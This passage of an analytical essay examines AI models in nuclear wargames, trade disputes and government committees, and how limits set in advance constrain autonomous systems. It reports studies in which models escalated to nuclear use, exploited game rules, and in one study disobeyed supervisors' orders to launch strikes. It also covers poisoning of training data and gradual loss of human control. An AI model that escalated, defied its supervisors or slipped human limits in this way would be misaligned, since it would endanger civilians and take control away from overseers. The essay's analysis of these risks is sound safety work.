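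Restraint benefits a player only if the other side can reward it later. That is impossible on the last turn of a game, so a player that is behind has nothing to lose by escalating. Real crises rarely have a known last turn, but an ultimatum or a tariff that takes effect on a fixed date can create something similar.

The number of games was small, and Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. Something else in the scenarios with deadlines, such as the threat of a regime's collapse, could therefore explain part of the change. Still, the change was large enough that anyone testing a system for use under time pressure should not rely on tests without time pressure.

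### Models that almost never escalate

An earlier experiment by the same researcher had nearly the opposite result. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models one-off decisions about a crisis at sea, a border dispute and a disrupted trade route. The models could negotiate, match the opponent or escalate, and the odds made all three options equally good on average. The models escalated only once in 720 valid decisions in English. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the five models, and it used nuclear weapons in most of its games in the later experiment.

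The models negotiated in 57% of these decisions and matched in 43%. Matching corresponds to a k of 1, so it doesn't make a dispute grow by itself, but it leaves no margin for misunderstandings. In the two military disputes, the models matched the opponent 39% of the time when the text described something to gain and 75% when it described something to lose, although the odds were the same. In a real escalation, both sides may well think they are losing.

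The models negotiated in 85% of their decisions in the trade-route dispute, compared with 42% in the other two disputes. This is some evidence that a language model would be less aggressive in a tariff dispute than in a military one, but it comes from one scenario in which no opponent responds.

Jensen and colleagues asked AI models for single decisions on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, has 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They put different real countries in the same situations, asked eight models each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

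The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats. Recommendations of actual nuclear use stayed below 2% for every model, and Claude made none. The average rate of threats and strikes combined was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies, since the models sometimes mentioned them in their reasoning.

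The models often gave different answers to the same question. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asked the same question again a minute later might get a different answer.

A low rate for a single decision can also become a high one over a whole exchange. If a system has to answer ten times during a crisis, with the same independent 8% chance of recommending a nuclear option each time, the chance that it does so at least once is 57%. At 23% per answer, it is 93%. Real answers would not be independent, because the models recommended nuclear options much more often in some scenarios than in others.

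### Can better instructions lower k?

Elbaum and Panter tested two simple ways to reduce escalation. They repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. They chose it because it had little safety training, which should make it harder to restrain.

One method was to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to almost 0. This cut the average escalation score by 48%. The other method was to change the prompt. Instructing each country to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation, without that instruction, cut the score by only 8%.

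These are large effects for such small changes, but they aren't enough to support Elbaum and Panter's conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. On the last day of the simulation, the scores were only about 40% lower than in the original version, and the countries still escalated to some extent. The experiment also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals.

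A more serious problem is that all eight countries received the same calming instructions, whereas a government in a real dispute can only change its own system. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained, and its opponents exploited that and won every time. In the simple model, one side can calm a dispute by keeping its k low, but a government that loses territory while doing so may switch the instructions off.

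### Language models in trade talks

Trade researchers have built simulations too, though these don't test retaliation directly. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six fictional countries that trade goods such as cobalt and machinery over five years. Once a year, the software agents running the countries can negotiate and sign deals on tariffs and on the share of a product that one country buys from another. They can also change their import barriers or support their own industries without anyone's agreement.

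Each deal affects countries that had no part in it. Suppose a country buys half of its cobalt from X and a quarter each from Y and Z. If it agrees to buy 40% from Y, the simulation shrinks the other shares in proportion, so X falls to 40% and Z to 20%. If Y's mines can produce only half of what Y promised, the buyer also ends up short of cobalt.

Kong and colleagues scored the results with an index that combines economic growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and whether countries got the supplies they needed. All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

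| Agent | Share of proposals accepted | Final economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model | 75% | 57.1 |
| Language model with memory of the current run | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC, the researchers' own agent | 85% | 68.8 |

The plain language model was good at reaching agreements, but its deals often achieved little. Kong and colleagues identify two kinds of failure. In one, the countries agree on something vague, such as better market access, that the simulation can't turn into a valid tariff or trade share. In the other, the deal is valid but does little good, for example because the seller can't deliver. TACTIC did better partly because it kept a record of what earlier deals had produced. Over 20 consecutive runs, its score rose from 58 to 73.

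The researchers argue that the number of agreements is a poor measure of success. Their table only partly supports this, because the agents with more agreements also had higher scores in every case. They designed both the test and the winning agent, and acknowledge that the two may suit each other unusually well.

TradeWar provides little evidence about tariff wars because its main scores measure how well the countries' economies do, not whether agents answered one tariff with a higher one. It is more useful for studying how to de-escalate a dispute. In May 2025, American and Chinese officials needed a deal that both countries could carry out, and an agent that only produces friendly wording would not have helped them much.

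*TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) instead uses a benchmark of 1,170 real complaints that World Trade Organization (WTO) members discussed in at least two meetings between 1995 and 2026. In one, China objected three times to Türkiye's extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Türkiye at first only thanked China for its interest, then six months later defended the tariffs as protection for a young industry. The average complaint lasted two and a half years and came up at about six meetings, or roughly one exchange every six months.

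Six models had to use these records to work out which products a dispute was about, identify the defending country after software had hidden its name, and write that country's final statement. They identified the country 81% to 93% of the time, even when every country's name was hidden, but were better at recognising Western countries than others. The records are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

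The models did worse at identifying products. About 39% of the product categories listed by GLM-5.2, the best model overall, were wrong. The final statements were fluent and suitably diplomatic but had little in common with what the countries had said. None of the tasks required a model to choose a tariff. The results suggest that language models could help a trade official search years of meeting minutes, but that she should check the details and write the reply herself.

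### Why the results conflict

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the nuclear experiments and seems to behave very differently in each. The third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), had nine models advise the only nuclear power in a fictional two-country board game. A launch won the game at once, and the other country could not retaliate.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
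|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Choose one move in a game that a nuclear strike always wins | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Payne (2026) | Play a nuclear crisis against an opponent who responds | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of games, but never deliberately chose all-out war |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real country | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

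The available actions explain much of this. In the prompt, Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, but didn't mention harm to civilians or any other downside. Launching is the correct move under those rules, so it is weak evidence that the same model would recommend a strike to a government that could lose cities. For their benchmark, Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" added, and the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. When they did, they usually proposed a mixture of the listed options or attached conditions to one, so a short list can make a model look more decisive than it is.

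The wording of a prompt can affect a model's decisions even when the options stay the same. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of Touchent's English runs but only 17% of the Japanese ones. When Claude was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised that to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37%.

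No language is reliably safer than another, though. When Claude was winning, French prompts cut its launches from 40% to 0%, but in the same scenario they raised Gemini Pro's from 53% to 100%. In Payne's 2025 study, the models escalated in 12 of 245 decisions when given the border dispute in French and in none of 240 when given it in English.

The model's generation also matters, but newer models aren't always more restrained. In Rivera and colleagues' wargame, GPT-4 was far more restrained than GPT-3.5. The much newer models in Payne's experiment used nuclear weapons in most of their games, but the two experiments' games differed too much to show a trend. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 more recent models disobeyed their supervisors' orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

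All of these experiments also lack real stakes. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model that treats the question as a game may play to win. People in wargames face no real stakes either, yet they seem to be more careful. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same US–China crisis. Jensen and colleagues' benchmark has no human answers for comparison.

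### From simulations to deployed systems

The simulations show that some models readily make nuclear threats, give different answers to the same question and become more aggressive when they are about to lose. They can't show how likely a system in use is to do the same, because its instructions, data and permitted actions would be different. For instance, Claude helps the US military process targets in Maven, which is a different task from trying to win a simulated war in 12 turns.

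Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as people will use it, with its own prompts, documents and tools. For a system that answers an opponent, a useful test would also need an opponent that answers back, many repeated runs, and versions with and without a deadline. A defence ministry could run such tests on its own software, but they wouldn't be enough, because the course of a dispute depends on both sides' replies. In Payne's simulation, two copies of Claude finished their game in 7 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 took 40. The ministry can't choose its opponent's software, and the opponent is unlikely to provide it for testing.

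## What a committee contributes, and what is lost when one system replaces it

In 2025, the European Union took four weeks to agree on a reply to a foreign tariff, and 27 member states had a vote. A language model can recommend a reply in seconds, but a government that wants to replace such a committee with software needs to know what it would lose.

A committee can provide at least four things. Its members may judge more accurately together than alone. Each vote or signature that a measure needs is another chance to stop it. Members can represent people the measure will affect, as the wine-producing countries did when they objected to a tariff on bourbon. Members also have to give reasons to one another, and often to a court or the public. Software could be more accurate than a committee and still provide none of the other three.

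### Seven votes or one source

The argument about accuracy goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. His theorem of 1785 concerns a majority vote between two options, such as guilty and innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists two assumptions about the voters. They are competent, meaning they are right more often than wrong, and independent, meaning they don't tend to make their mistakes on the same cases. If both assumptions hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one.

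Suppose seven officials vote on whether a foreign government will back down if theirs retaliates. Each official is right 70% of the time, and the majority is right if at least four of them are. The chance that exactly k officials are right is:

C(7, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁷⁻ᵏ

C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k officials out of seven. The formula gives a 22.7% chance that exactly four officials are right, 31.8% for five, 24.7% for six and 8.2% for all seven, so the majority is right about 87% of the time.

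If all seven officials take their view from the same intelligence report, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is still right only 70% of the time. Voting can also make decisions less accurate. If the officials judge independently but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time.

Most committees fall between full independence and reliance on a single source. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors normally see one shared body of evidence, which breaks Condorcet's assumption of independence. Suppose the evidence in a trade dispute points the right way 80% of the time, and each official reads it correctly 85% of the time. One official is right 71% of the time and a committee of seven 79%. Even a committee of a thousand could not get above 80%, because adding officials doesn't correct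 misleading evidence.

Correlated errors are mistakes that several judges make on the same cases, so adding judges corrects little. They are hard to avoid in a well-run committee. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. For example, officials who read the same briefing may each judge better but also become more likely to make the same mistake.

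### What a second signature does

A committee can also make bad decisions rarer by requiring more people to agree. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models this with members who sometimes reject good projects and sometimes approve bad ones. Suppose each member approves 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, and members err independently.

| Who must approve | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
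|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two officials | 81% | 1% |
| Either of two officials | 99% | 19% |
| At least two of three officials | 97% | 3% |

A second required signature cuts wrong approvals of bad proposals from 10% to 1%, but it also blocks another 9% of the good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. If there are 50 good and 50 bad proposals, and approving a good one gains 1 point while approving a bad one loses 1, then one signature yields 45 − 5 = 40 points and two yield the same total, 40.5 − 0.5 = 40. If approving a bad proposal loses 10 points instead, one signature yields 45 − 50 = −5 points and two yield 40.5 − 5 = 35.5.

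Sah and Stiglitz reach the same conclusion more generally. Majority rule is best when members make both kinds of mistake equally often and the average proposal breaks even, and the committee should require more agreement as proposals get worse. They also account for the effort of reading proposals. Both officials in a committee read all 100 proposals, while the second official in a hierarchy reads only the 50 that the first approved, and the approvals are the same.

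Now suppose software replaces the two officials and makes half as many mistakes as either, approving 95% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones. When a bad proposal loses 10 points, the software yields 22.5 points, fewer than the two officials together, although each of them is less accurate. Engineers could close the gap by making the software stricter. But if the software and one official both have to approve, they yield about 40 points, more than the software alone or the two officials, provided the official judges each proposal herself. If she signs whatever the software approves, the yield falls back to 22.5 points.

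### Consent and reasons

Sah and Stiglitz assume that all members want the same thing and differ only in their judgement. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that jury theorems assume one option is objectively correct. Neither assumption fits the argument over bourbon. A French minister who votes against the tariff does so because French growers, who are her voters, would bear the cost of American retaliation, not because she has misread the evidence.

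When France's representative votes for a tariff list, her government has agreed to it and she has to defend it at home, which makes it harder for France to back out once retaliation starts. Software could probably predict her objection from trade figures, and officials could use the prediction to draft a list she would accept, but the prediction would not commit France to that list.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces the legal duty to give reasons in the United States to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Expert agencies can solve technical problems, but judges, legislators and the public struggle to follow their work. American law therefore came to require agencies to keep records, disclose information and explain their decisions.

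This helps outsiders find mistakes without repeating the whole analysis. Economists spotted the wrong pass-through rate in the 2025 tariff formula within days because the government had published the formula. But the requirement doesn't ensure that decisions are correct. Caputo observes that courts often ask whether an agency's decision was plausible, which is easier to show.

Caputo distinguishes between outsiders' need to understand why the government acted and their need to know who is responsible. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any tariff list, but that justification may help outsiders understand the decision only if it describes how the system really reached its answer. It doesn't meet the second need, because the model can't provide a person who will lose her job if the explanation is false.

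### Students in charge of interest rates

Alan Blinder came to think that committees were slow while serving as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates by committee. Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* with groups of five students, mostly from Princeton. Each student played the same games alone and in the group.

In one game, a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that was half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the players had to say which. They could see as many as 40 draws but lost a point for each one they waited after the change. In the other game, they set the interest rate in a simulated economy for 20 quarters, trying to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. Government spending rose or fell at a random time, which the players were not told.

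| | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Urn: correct colour | 84.3% | 89.3% |
| Urn: average delay | 6.4 draws | 6.6 draws |
| Economy: first rate change in the wrong direction | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| Economy: average delay | 2.45 quarters | 2.30 quarters |

The groups were clearly more accurate. The differences in delay were not statistically significant, which surprised Blinder and Morgan, who had expected groups to be slower.

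But they measured delay by how much new information the players waited for, not by time. They kept no systematic record of the minutes but were "quite certain" that the groups took longer. For a central bank, information is the right measure because new figures arrive slowly and the length of a meeting matters little. A trade ministry with weeks to respond is in a similar position. The finding doesn't help a drone group that has 40 seconds to choose a target.

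If five independent players are each right 84.3% of the time, Condorcet's formula predicts that the majority will be right about 97% of the time. The groups were right only 89.3% of the time. One likely reason is that all five members watched the same draws, so an unlucky run of blue balls misled everyone.

*Committees versus individuals*, a similar experiment at the London School of Economics, found that majority voting explained some of the improvement, and linked a significant further benefit to members sharing information and watching how the others voted. A system that collects separate yes-or-no answers from experts would lose that further benefit.

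Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the economy game with 252 students at Berkeley. Groups again did better than individuals, but groups of eight were barely better than groups of four. Making the best individual player the leader didn't help. This suggests that a government could get most of the benefit of a committee from a handful of people, although students managing a simple model economy are a weak guide to how ministers would handle a trade war.

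### The case against committees

The Princeton experiments also show how easily members conform. Each group had to decide unanimously in some rounds and by majority in others, but the rule made almost no difference to the results. Once three or four students agreed, the others usually went along immediately. If holdouts give up that quickly, giving everyone a veto may offer very little protection.

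Real committees also have powerful chairs. Blinder and Morgan cite an estimate that the views of Arthur Burns, who led the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, carried about as much weight as those of all the other members of its rate-setting committee combined. Such a committee may be much closer to a single adviser than its size suggests.

Delays can be severe when procedures pile up. Caputo describes how the US government took three years to change a single number, its limit for fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. Each requirement may have been reasonable when someone added it, but together they made the decision slower and harder for the public to follow.

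Sharing a decision can also leave nobody feeling responsible for it. If twelve officials approve a disastrous tariff, each can say that the others agreed. One remedy is to put a single person in charge. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the leaders of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo interprets the ruling partly as an attempt to make responsibility clearer, even if it means losing expertise. Replacing the committee with software would not make responsibility clearer, because the minister could blame the supplier and the supplier could blame the minister's instructions.

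Finally, an organised interest can capture a committee, gaining influence at everyone else's expense. A steelmaker that stands to earn millions from a tariff will send lawyers to the hearing, but a shopper who will pay 40 cents more for a saucepan will not. Software that weighed each side's stake by its size might treat the shopper more fairly, as long as the steelmaker's lawyers had no say in how it weighed the two.

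### Can a panel of AI models replace the members?

A government could try to keep the benefits of a group by having several AI models vote. In the nuclear benchmark described earlier, models often gave different answers when researchers repeated a question, so a majority of seven answers would be steadier than one. But voting only removes mistakes that the models don't share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same errors. It compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

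Models from the same company were more alike, but the more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even when their makers and designs differed. A government that bought the best model from each of several companies would therefore tend to get a panel of models that make especially similar mistakes.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest, and people might choose it too. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the models with a group of people on those questions, so their figures don't establish that a human committee would give more diverse answers.

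*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) attempts a comparison with people. Spiro gave 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. He cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging the forecasts of three equally good models reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with two-thirds if their errors were unrelated.

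However, the measure exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast. Two forecasters who forecast roughly 50% on every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both would be about 0.5 too high or too low on the same questions. The human figure comes from earlier research, so it may not be comparable. The models were also much less accurate than the website's human forecasters, who had the advantage of following events as they happened.

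Together, the two studies make a good case that a panel of models is worth much less than its size suggests, but they don't give a reliable number for how much less in a particular decision. Suppose each model on a panel is wrong 20% of the time, and 15% of cases mislead every model at once. If the remaining errors are independent, a panel of seven is right 85% of the time, and adding hundreds more models would not raise that.

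Using one model to check another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

### Imitating the Federal Reserve

Several researchers have built panels of language models that simulate real committees. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. Each simulated member studies economic figures and the Beige Book, the Fed's report on regional business conditions. The members then debate the options and vote. For meetings in 2023 and 2024, the best version predicted the real decision 93.75% of the time.

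The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so this probably means 15 out of 16. It left rates unchanged at nine of the 16, so a program that always predicted no change would have scored 56%. The simulation did far better, but 16 meetings is a small sample. The decisions were also public by the time of the experiment, so the models could have seen some of them in training.

*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) reports a longer test, covering 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025, with less impressive results. Its simulated committee had an F1 score of 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false predictions and missed ones. Without discussion, the models leaned strongly towards leaving rates unchanged, and debate reduced that bias. So discussion can help software members too, even though these all came from one family of models.

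Both simulations are designed to predict what the human committee did. Neither tests whether the software would have set better rates, and a perfect imitation would repeat the Fed's mistakes. If software replaced the committee, there would also be no new human decisions for the simulation to learn from or be checked against.

Blinder and Morgan's game is a better test because it scores players on unemployment and inflation rather than on their resemblance to anyone. Researchers could compare the scores of single models, panels of models, and mixed groups of people and models.

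### Keeping the committee and adding an adviser

An obvious reply to these problems is that a committee can keep the right to decide and use the system as an adviser. Governments already use AI widely in supporting roles. Caputo reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as "high-impact".

Whether an adviser improves accuracy depends on how many members follow it. Suppose the seven officials, each right 70% of the time, get software that is right 80% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of theirs. Some officials always vote for its recommendation, and the others keep using their own judgement.

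| Officials who always follow the software | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| One | 89% |
| Two | 88% |
| Three | 84% |
| Four or more | 80% |

The software is better than any single official, so each has a good reason to follow it. But if four of them follow it, the software decides every vote and the committee becomes less accurate than it was without any advice. Members can reduce this risk by writing down their own view before they see the recommendation. This only works if they have their own information and enough time, since automation bias is harder to resist in a hurry.

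There is little direct evidence on how much real groups defer to AI models. Spiro looked for signs that forecasts on Metaculus had moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT came out, using 179 questions that were open before and after. He found none that he could separate from ordinary learning about events. But the test was so small that it would have missed an effect as large as his best estimate about three times out of four. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, and a minister's advisers may be readier to defer.

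In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) find that there isn't yet enough evidence to say how often people let AI decide for them. They argue that human approval means little unless the person has the time, information and incentives to contest the answer. An AI adviser that drafts the options, ranks them and writes the briefing may leave a committee with little to do but vote.

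### One target to attack

When a single system replaces a committee, an opponent has to corrupt only that system instead of a majority of the members. Suppose a hostile government has a 10% chance of secretly influencing any one official. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, its chance of influencing at least four of the committee's seven officials, enough to control the vote, is about 0.3%. If one program makes the decision and is no harder to corrupt than one official, the chance is at least 10%.

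In the Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicts that any AI system that makes recommendations to a government "will be hacked", and says that Russia is already manipulating AI training data. An attacker can do this without access to a ministry's computers, by filling the internet with propaganda that a model's developers later collect as training data.

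Keeping the committee helps against crude manipulation. If the software recommended dropping all tariffs on Russian steel, somebody would ask why. The committee helps much less against small changes, for example if an attacker makes the software slightly overestimate the cost of sanctions. If seven officials all rely on that forecast, altering it misleads all of them, and they need at least one estimate from another source to notice the problem.

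Committee members leak secrets and take bribes too, and a ministry may find it easier to guard one system than seven people. Schneier expects governments to build their own models for sensitive negotiations, and mentions one from Switzerland's national computing centre. A government model would avoid the influence of a private company's commercial interests, but attackers would still have only one system to target.

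### The price of a job

Software that recommends a tariff has to compare things that people value differently. Suppose a program is choosing between two lists of products to put a tariff on. The broad list would save 3,000 jobs and cost consumers €400 million, while the narrow list would save 1,500 jobs and cost them €100 million. The broad list's extra 1,500 jobs would cost consumers €300 million, or €200,000 each.

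The program recommends the narrow list if an engineer has set the value of a job at €150,000, and the broad one if the figure is €250,000. Better trade data would not settle which figure is right. In a committee, the labour minister and the consumer minister would probably argue about it, but the software may take the figure from a settings file that neither has opened.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a less visible version of this problem, in which language models pick up values from their training and their makers' design choices, and users may treat the answers as neutral information. A model might consistently favour negotiation over retaliation, and a minister could not correct this by changing a single number.

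Limiting the program to an advisory role works well when its values are written in a settings file. The program can show the result for several values of a job, say from €100,000 to €300,000, and leave ministers to choose. They would see that the dispute depends on whether a job is worth more than €200,000, which might be clearer than a traditional briefing. Caputo hopes AI will be used this way, to bring out the assumptions behind an agency's decision so that outsiders can challenge them. This is harder with values that nobody has written down, and for those the committee would need advisers who disagree with the model and can explain why.

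### Who could take over again

A committee can reject a bad recommendation only if somebody can produce a better one. Suppose a trade ministry has 20 analysts who know how to build a tariff list. It buys software to do this work and stops replacing the 10% of analysts who leave each year. After five years it has 12 analysts, and after ten it has seven, some of whom haven't built a list for years. If the software then fails or an opponent corrupts it, the ministry can switch it off but no longer has enough practised analysts to build the lists itself.

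Staff skills can start to decline before the software works well. When people expect machines to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and students stop learning it, which makes the machines more necessary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". The paper's argument is about incentives in the economy as a whole, and it doesn't measure how quickly any government office has lost its skills.

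Committees also train their own members. In the economy game, students who played alone did not improve over their first ten rounds. After ten rounds in a group, their individual scores were about 3% higher. Blinder and Morgan attribute this to playing together. A ministry that hands its decisions to a system and stops discussing them may therefore also lose skill.

The argument that the committee still has the right to decide is weakest here. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Ministers with no analysts could still vote against the software's list, but they could not easily set a different goal and work out how to reach it.

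To avoid this, the ministry would have to keep paying people to do work the software already does, for instance by having analysts build every tenth list from scratch. This would preserve the analysts' skills and regularly check the software's work. But it is the kind of expense a finance ministry cuts first, because it appears to bring no benefit in a normal year.

### When leaders need fewer people to agree

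A government that depends on many people has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. The targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had more than 2,000 staff, and the one in the Scarlet Dragon exercises had about 20. If 5% of the staff refused an order they thought was criminal, the commander of the larger cell would face 100 objectors and probably a public scandal, while the commander of the smaller cell would need to replace one person.

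Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that governments and economies serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human labour. If AI replaces most of that labour, a state could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to represent its citizens. This could happen without any AI rebelling, through a series of replacements that each look sensible on their own.

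The argument is theoretical, and governments' dependence on human workers has not been a reliable safeguard in the past. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that governments staffed entirely by people have carried out genocides. They claim that such governments still had to meet some basic human needs to survive, and that a state run largely by machines might not have to.

Legal rules offer some protection that doesn't depend on anyone's labour. A regulation gives the EU's member states the right to vote on a retaliation list, and they would keep that right even if software did all of the Commission's analysis. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rules would last, because companies that profit from automation could use their wealth to change them. They also expect anyone who insists on human involvement to be at a competitive disadvantage.

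That pressure is much stronger in war than in trade. A trade ministry can spend four weeks consulting and survive, but an army whose opponent finds and strikes targets in ten minutes may lose people every time its own staff takes an hour. Its commanders could know exactly which mistakes the larger staff catches and still decide that it is too slow to keep.

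## Limits that can be set before a system acts

Staff who can't examine every strike in time can still decide beforehand where, when and how often a system may strike. Ministers who can't vote on every tariff change could likewise fix the highest rate, the products and the end date. The map a person drew for the Swedish drone test was also a limit set in advance. A committee can settle half a dozen such limits in an afternoon, however many actions the system later takes. But the members have to foresee what could go wrong, because they won't get another say once the system is running.

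### Place, time and target

An area limit keeps a system away from places where a mistake would do the most harm. If a commander lets her drones attack only inside a two-kilometre square around the supply depot, a school five kilometres away should be safe even if the software misidentifies it as a depot. This works only if the drones can locate themselves accurately. If jamming can throw off their position by 300 metres, she has to move each side of the square in by 300 metres, which reduces its area by about half, from 4 square kilometres to 1.96. The limit also does not protect a family that drives into the square.

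Area limits could stop some accidental escalation. In the flash-war example, suppose countries A and B let their software fire only at targets on their own side of the border. B's software would still shoot down A's stray drone, but A's software could not send three drones to attack B's launcher. The exchange would end after one shot unless an officer chose to continue it.

A time limit guards against acting on outdated information. The tanks in the earlier example scattered within twenty minutes, so permission to attack them might last only ten. When permission expires, the drone is still in the air with a bomb on board, so somebody must decide in advance whether it will fly home or crash into an empty field. A known deadline can also encourage rash choices. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline.

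A commander can also limit the type of target, for example to armoured vehicles. But the drone's recognition software has to enforce this limit, so if it mislabels a tractor as a tank, the tractor becomes a permitted target. An area limit relies on navigation instead, so a drone that has to satisfy both limits is safer than one that has to satisfy either alone. Customs computers apply a list of products more reliably because they only look up a code, though an importer can declare the wrong code.

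### How many actions get through

Suppose a system that acts 30 times a minute develops a fault, and people need four minutes to notice the fault and switch the system off. By then it has acted 30 × 4 = 120 times. If it has a cap of ten actions, it stops after 20 seconds, probably before anyone has understood the problem. The number of actions that get through is the smaller of two numbers:

actions = min(cap, actions per minute × minutes needed to stop the system)

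A limit on pace also reduces the number, but only if people can still reach the system.

| Limit | People stop it after 4 minutes | Nobody can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 30 more every minute |
| At most 10 a minute | 40 | 10 more every minute |
| At most 2 a minute | 8 | 2 more every minute |
| At most 10 in total | 10 | 10 |

In this example, a limit of ten actions a minute allows four times as many actions as a limit of ten in total, though the two look similar on a form. When jamming cuts the radio link, the per-minute limit only slows the damage, while the total limit still stops the system after ten actions.

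A group of drones makes counting harder. If each of six drones may drop ten bombs, the group may drop 60. The drones could keep a joint count by radio, but if one lost contact, its count could be out of date. The commander can avoid this by dividing the total in advance, say two bombs each for a total of 12. If one drone then crashes, the others cannot use its two bombs, and a drone that finds four targets can attack only two. A drone that explodes on impact can attack only once, but command software that sends targets to artillery has no such limit unless somebody adds one.

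A cap on the number of actions doesn't limit the damage each one does, so a limit on size is necessary too. Suppose a trade ministry lets a program raise a tariff by at most 5 percentage points at a time. If the program replies to a rival once a minute, the tariff can still rise by 50 points in ten minutes. A 10% ceiling on the tariff itself would stop a rise from zero after two replies. The ceiling wouldn't cover measures the ministry forgot to list, such as the export restrictions China used in April 2025.

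### Expiry and a second approval

Permission to use a system can also expire automatically unless a person renews it. This helps with changes too gradual to notice from day to day. For example, recognition software that worked in spring may be unreliable by autumn because the enemy's tanks look different. If permission expired after 90 days, somebody would have to test the software again. An expiry date could also have disabled the discontinued code that cost Knight Capital over $460 million.

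Expiry fails when renewal becomes a formality. If a committee has two hours to renew 40 systems, it can spend three minutes on each. Temporary permission can also be used to speed up deployment instead of limiting it. ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone equipment directs officials to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. Operators then get the equipment before the long-term paperwork is complete.

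A second approval is most valuable for irreversible steps. A drone could fly, search and circle by itself but need two people's consent before it drops a bomb. But the second person adds little protection if both rely on the same misleading screen.

Jamming is a harder problem. If the drones will lose contact in the corridor, both officers have to approve the target before the drones enter it, so their approval is several minutes old when the bomb falls.

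The committee also has to decide which steps can't be undone. The second approval for a large tariff should come before the rate takes effect, because lifting the tariff later won't bring back suppliers that have gone bankrupt.

### When the limit does the harm

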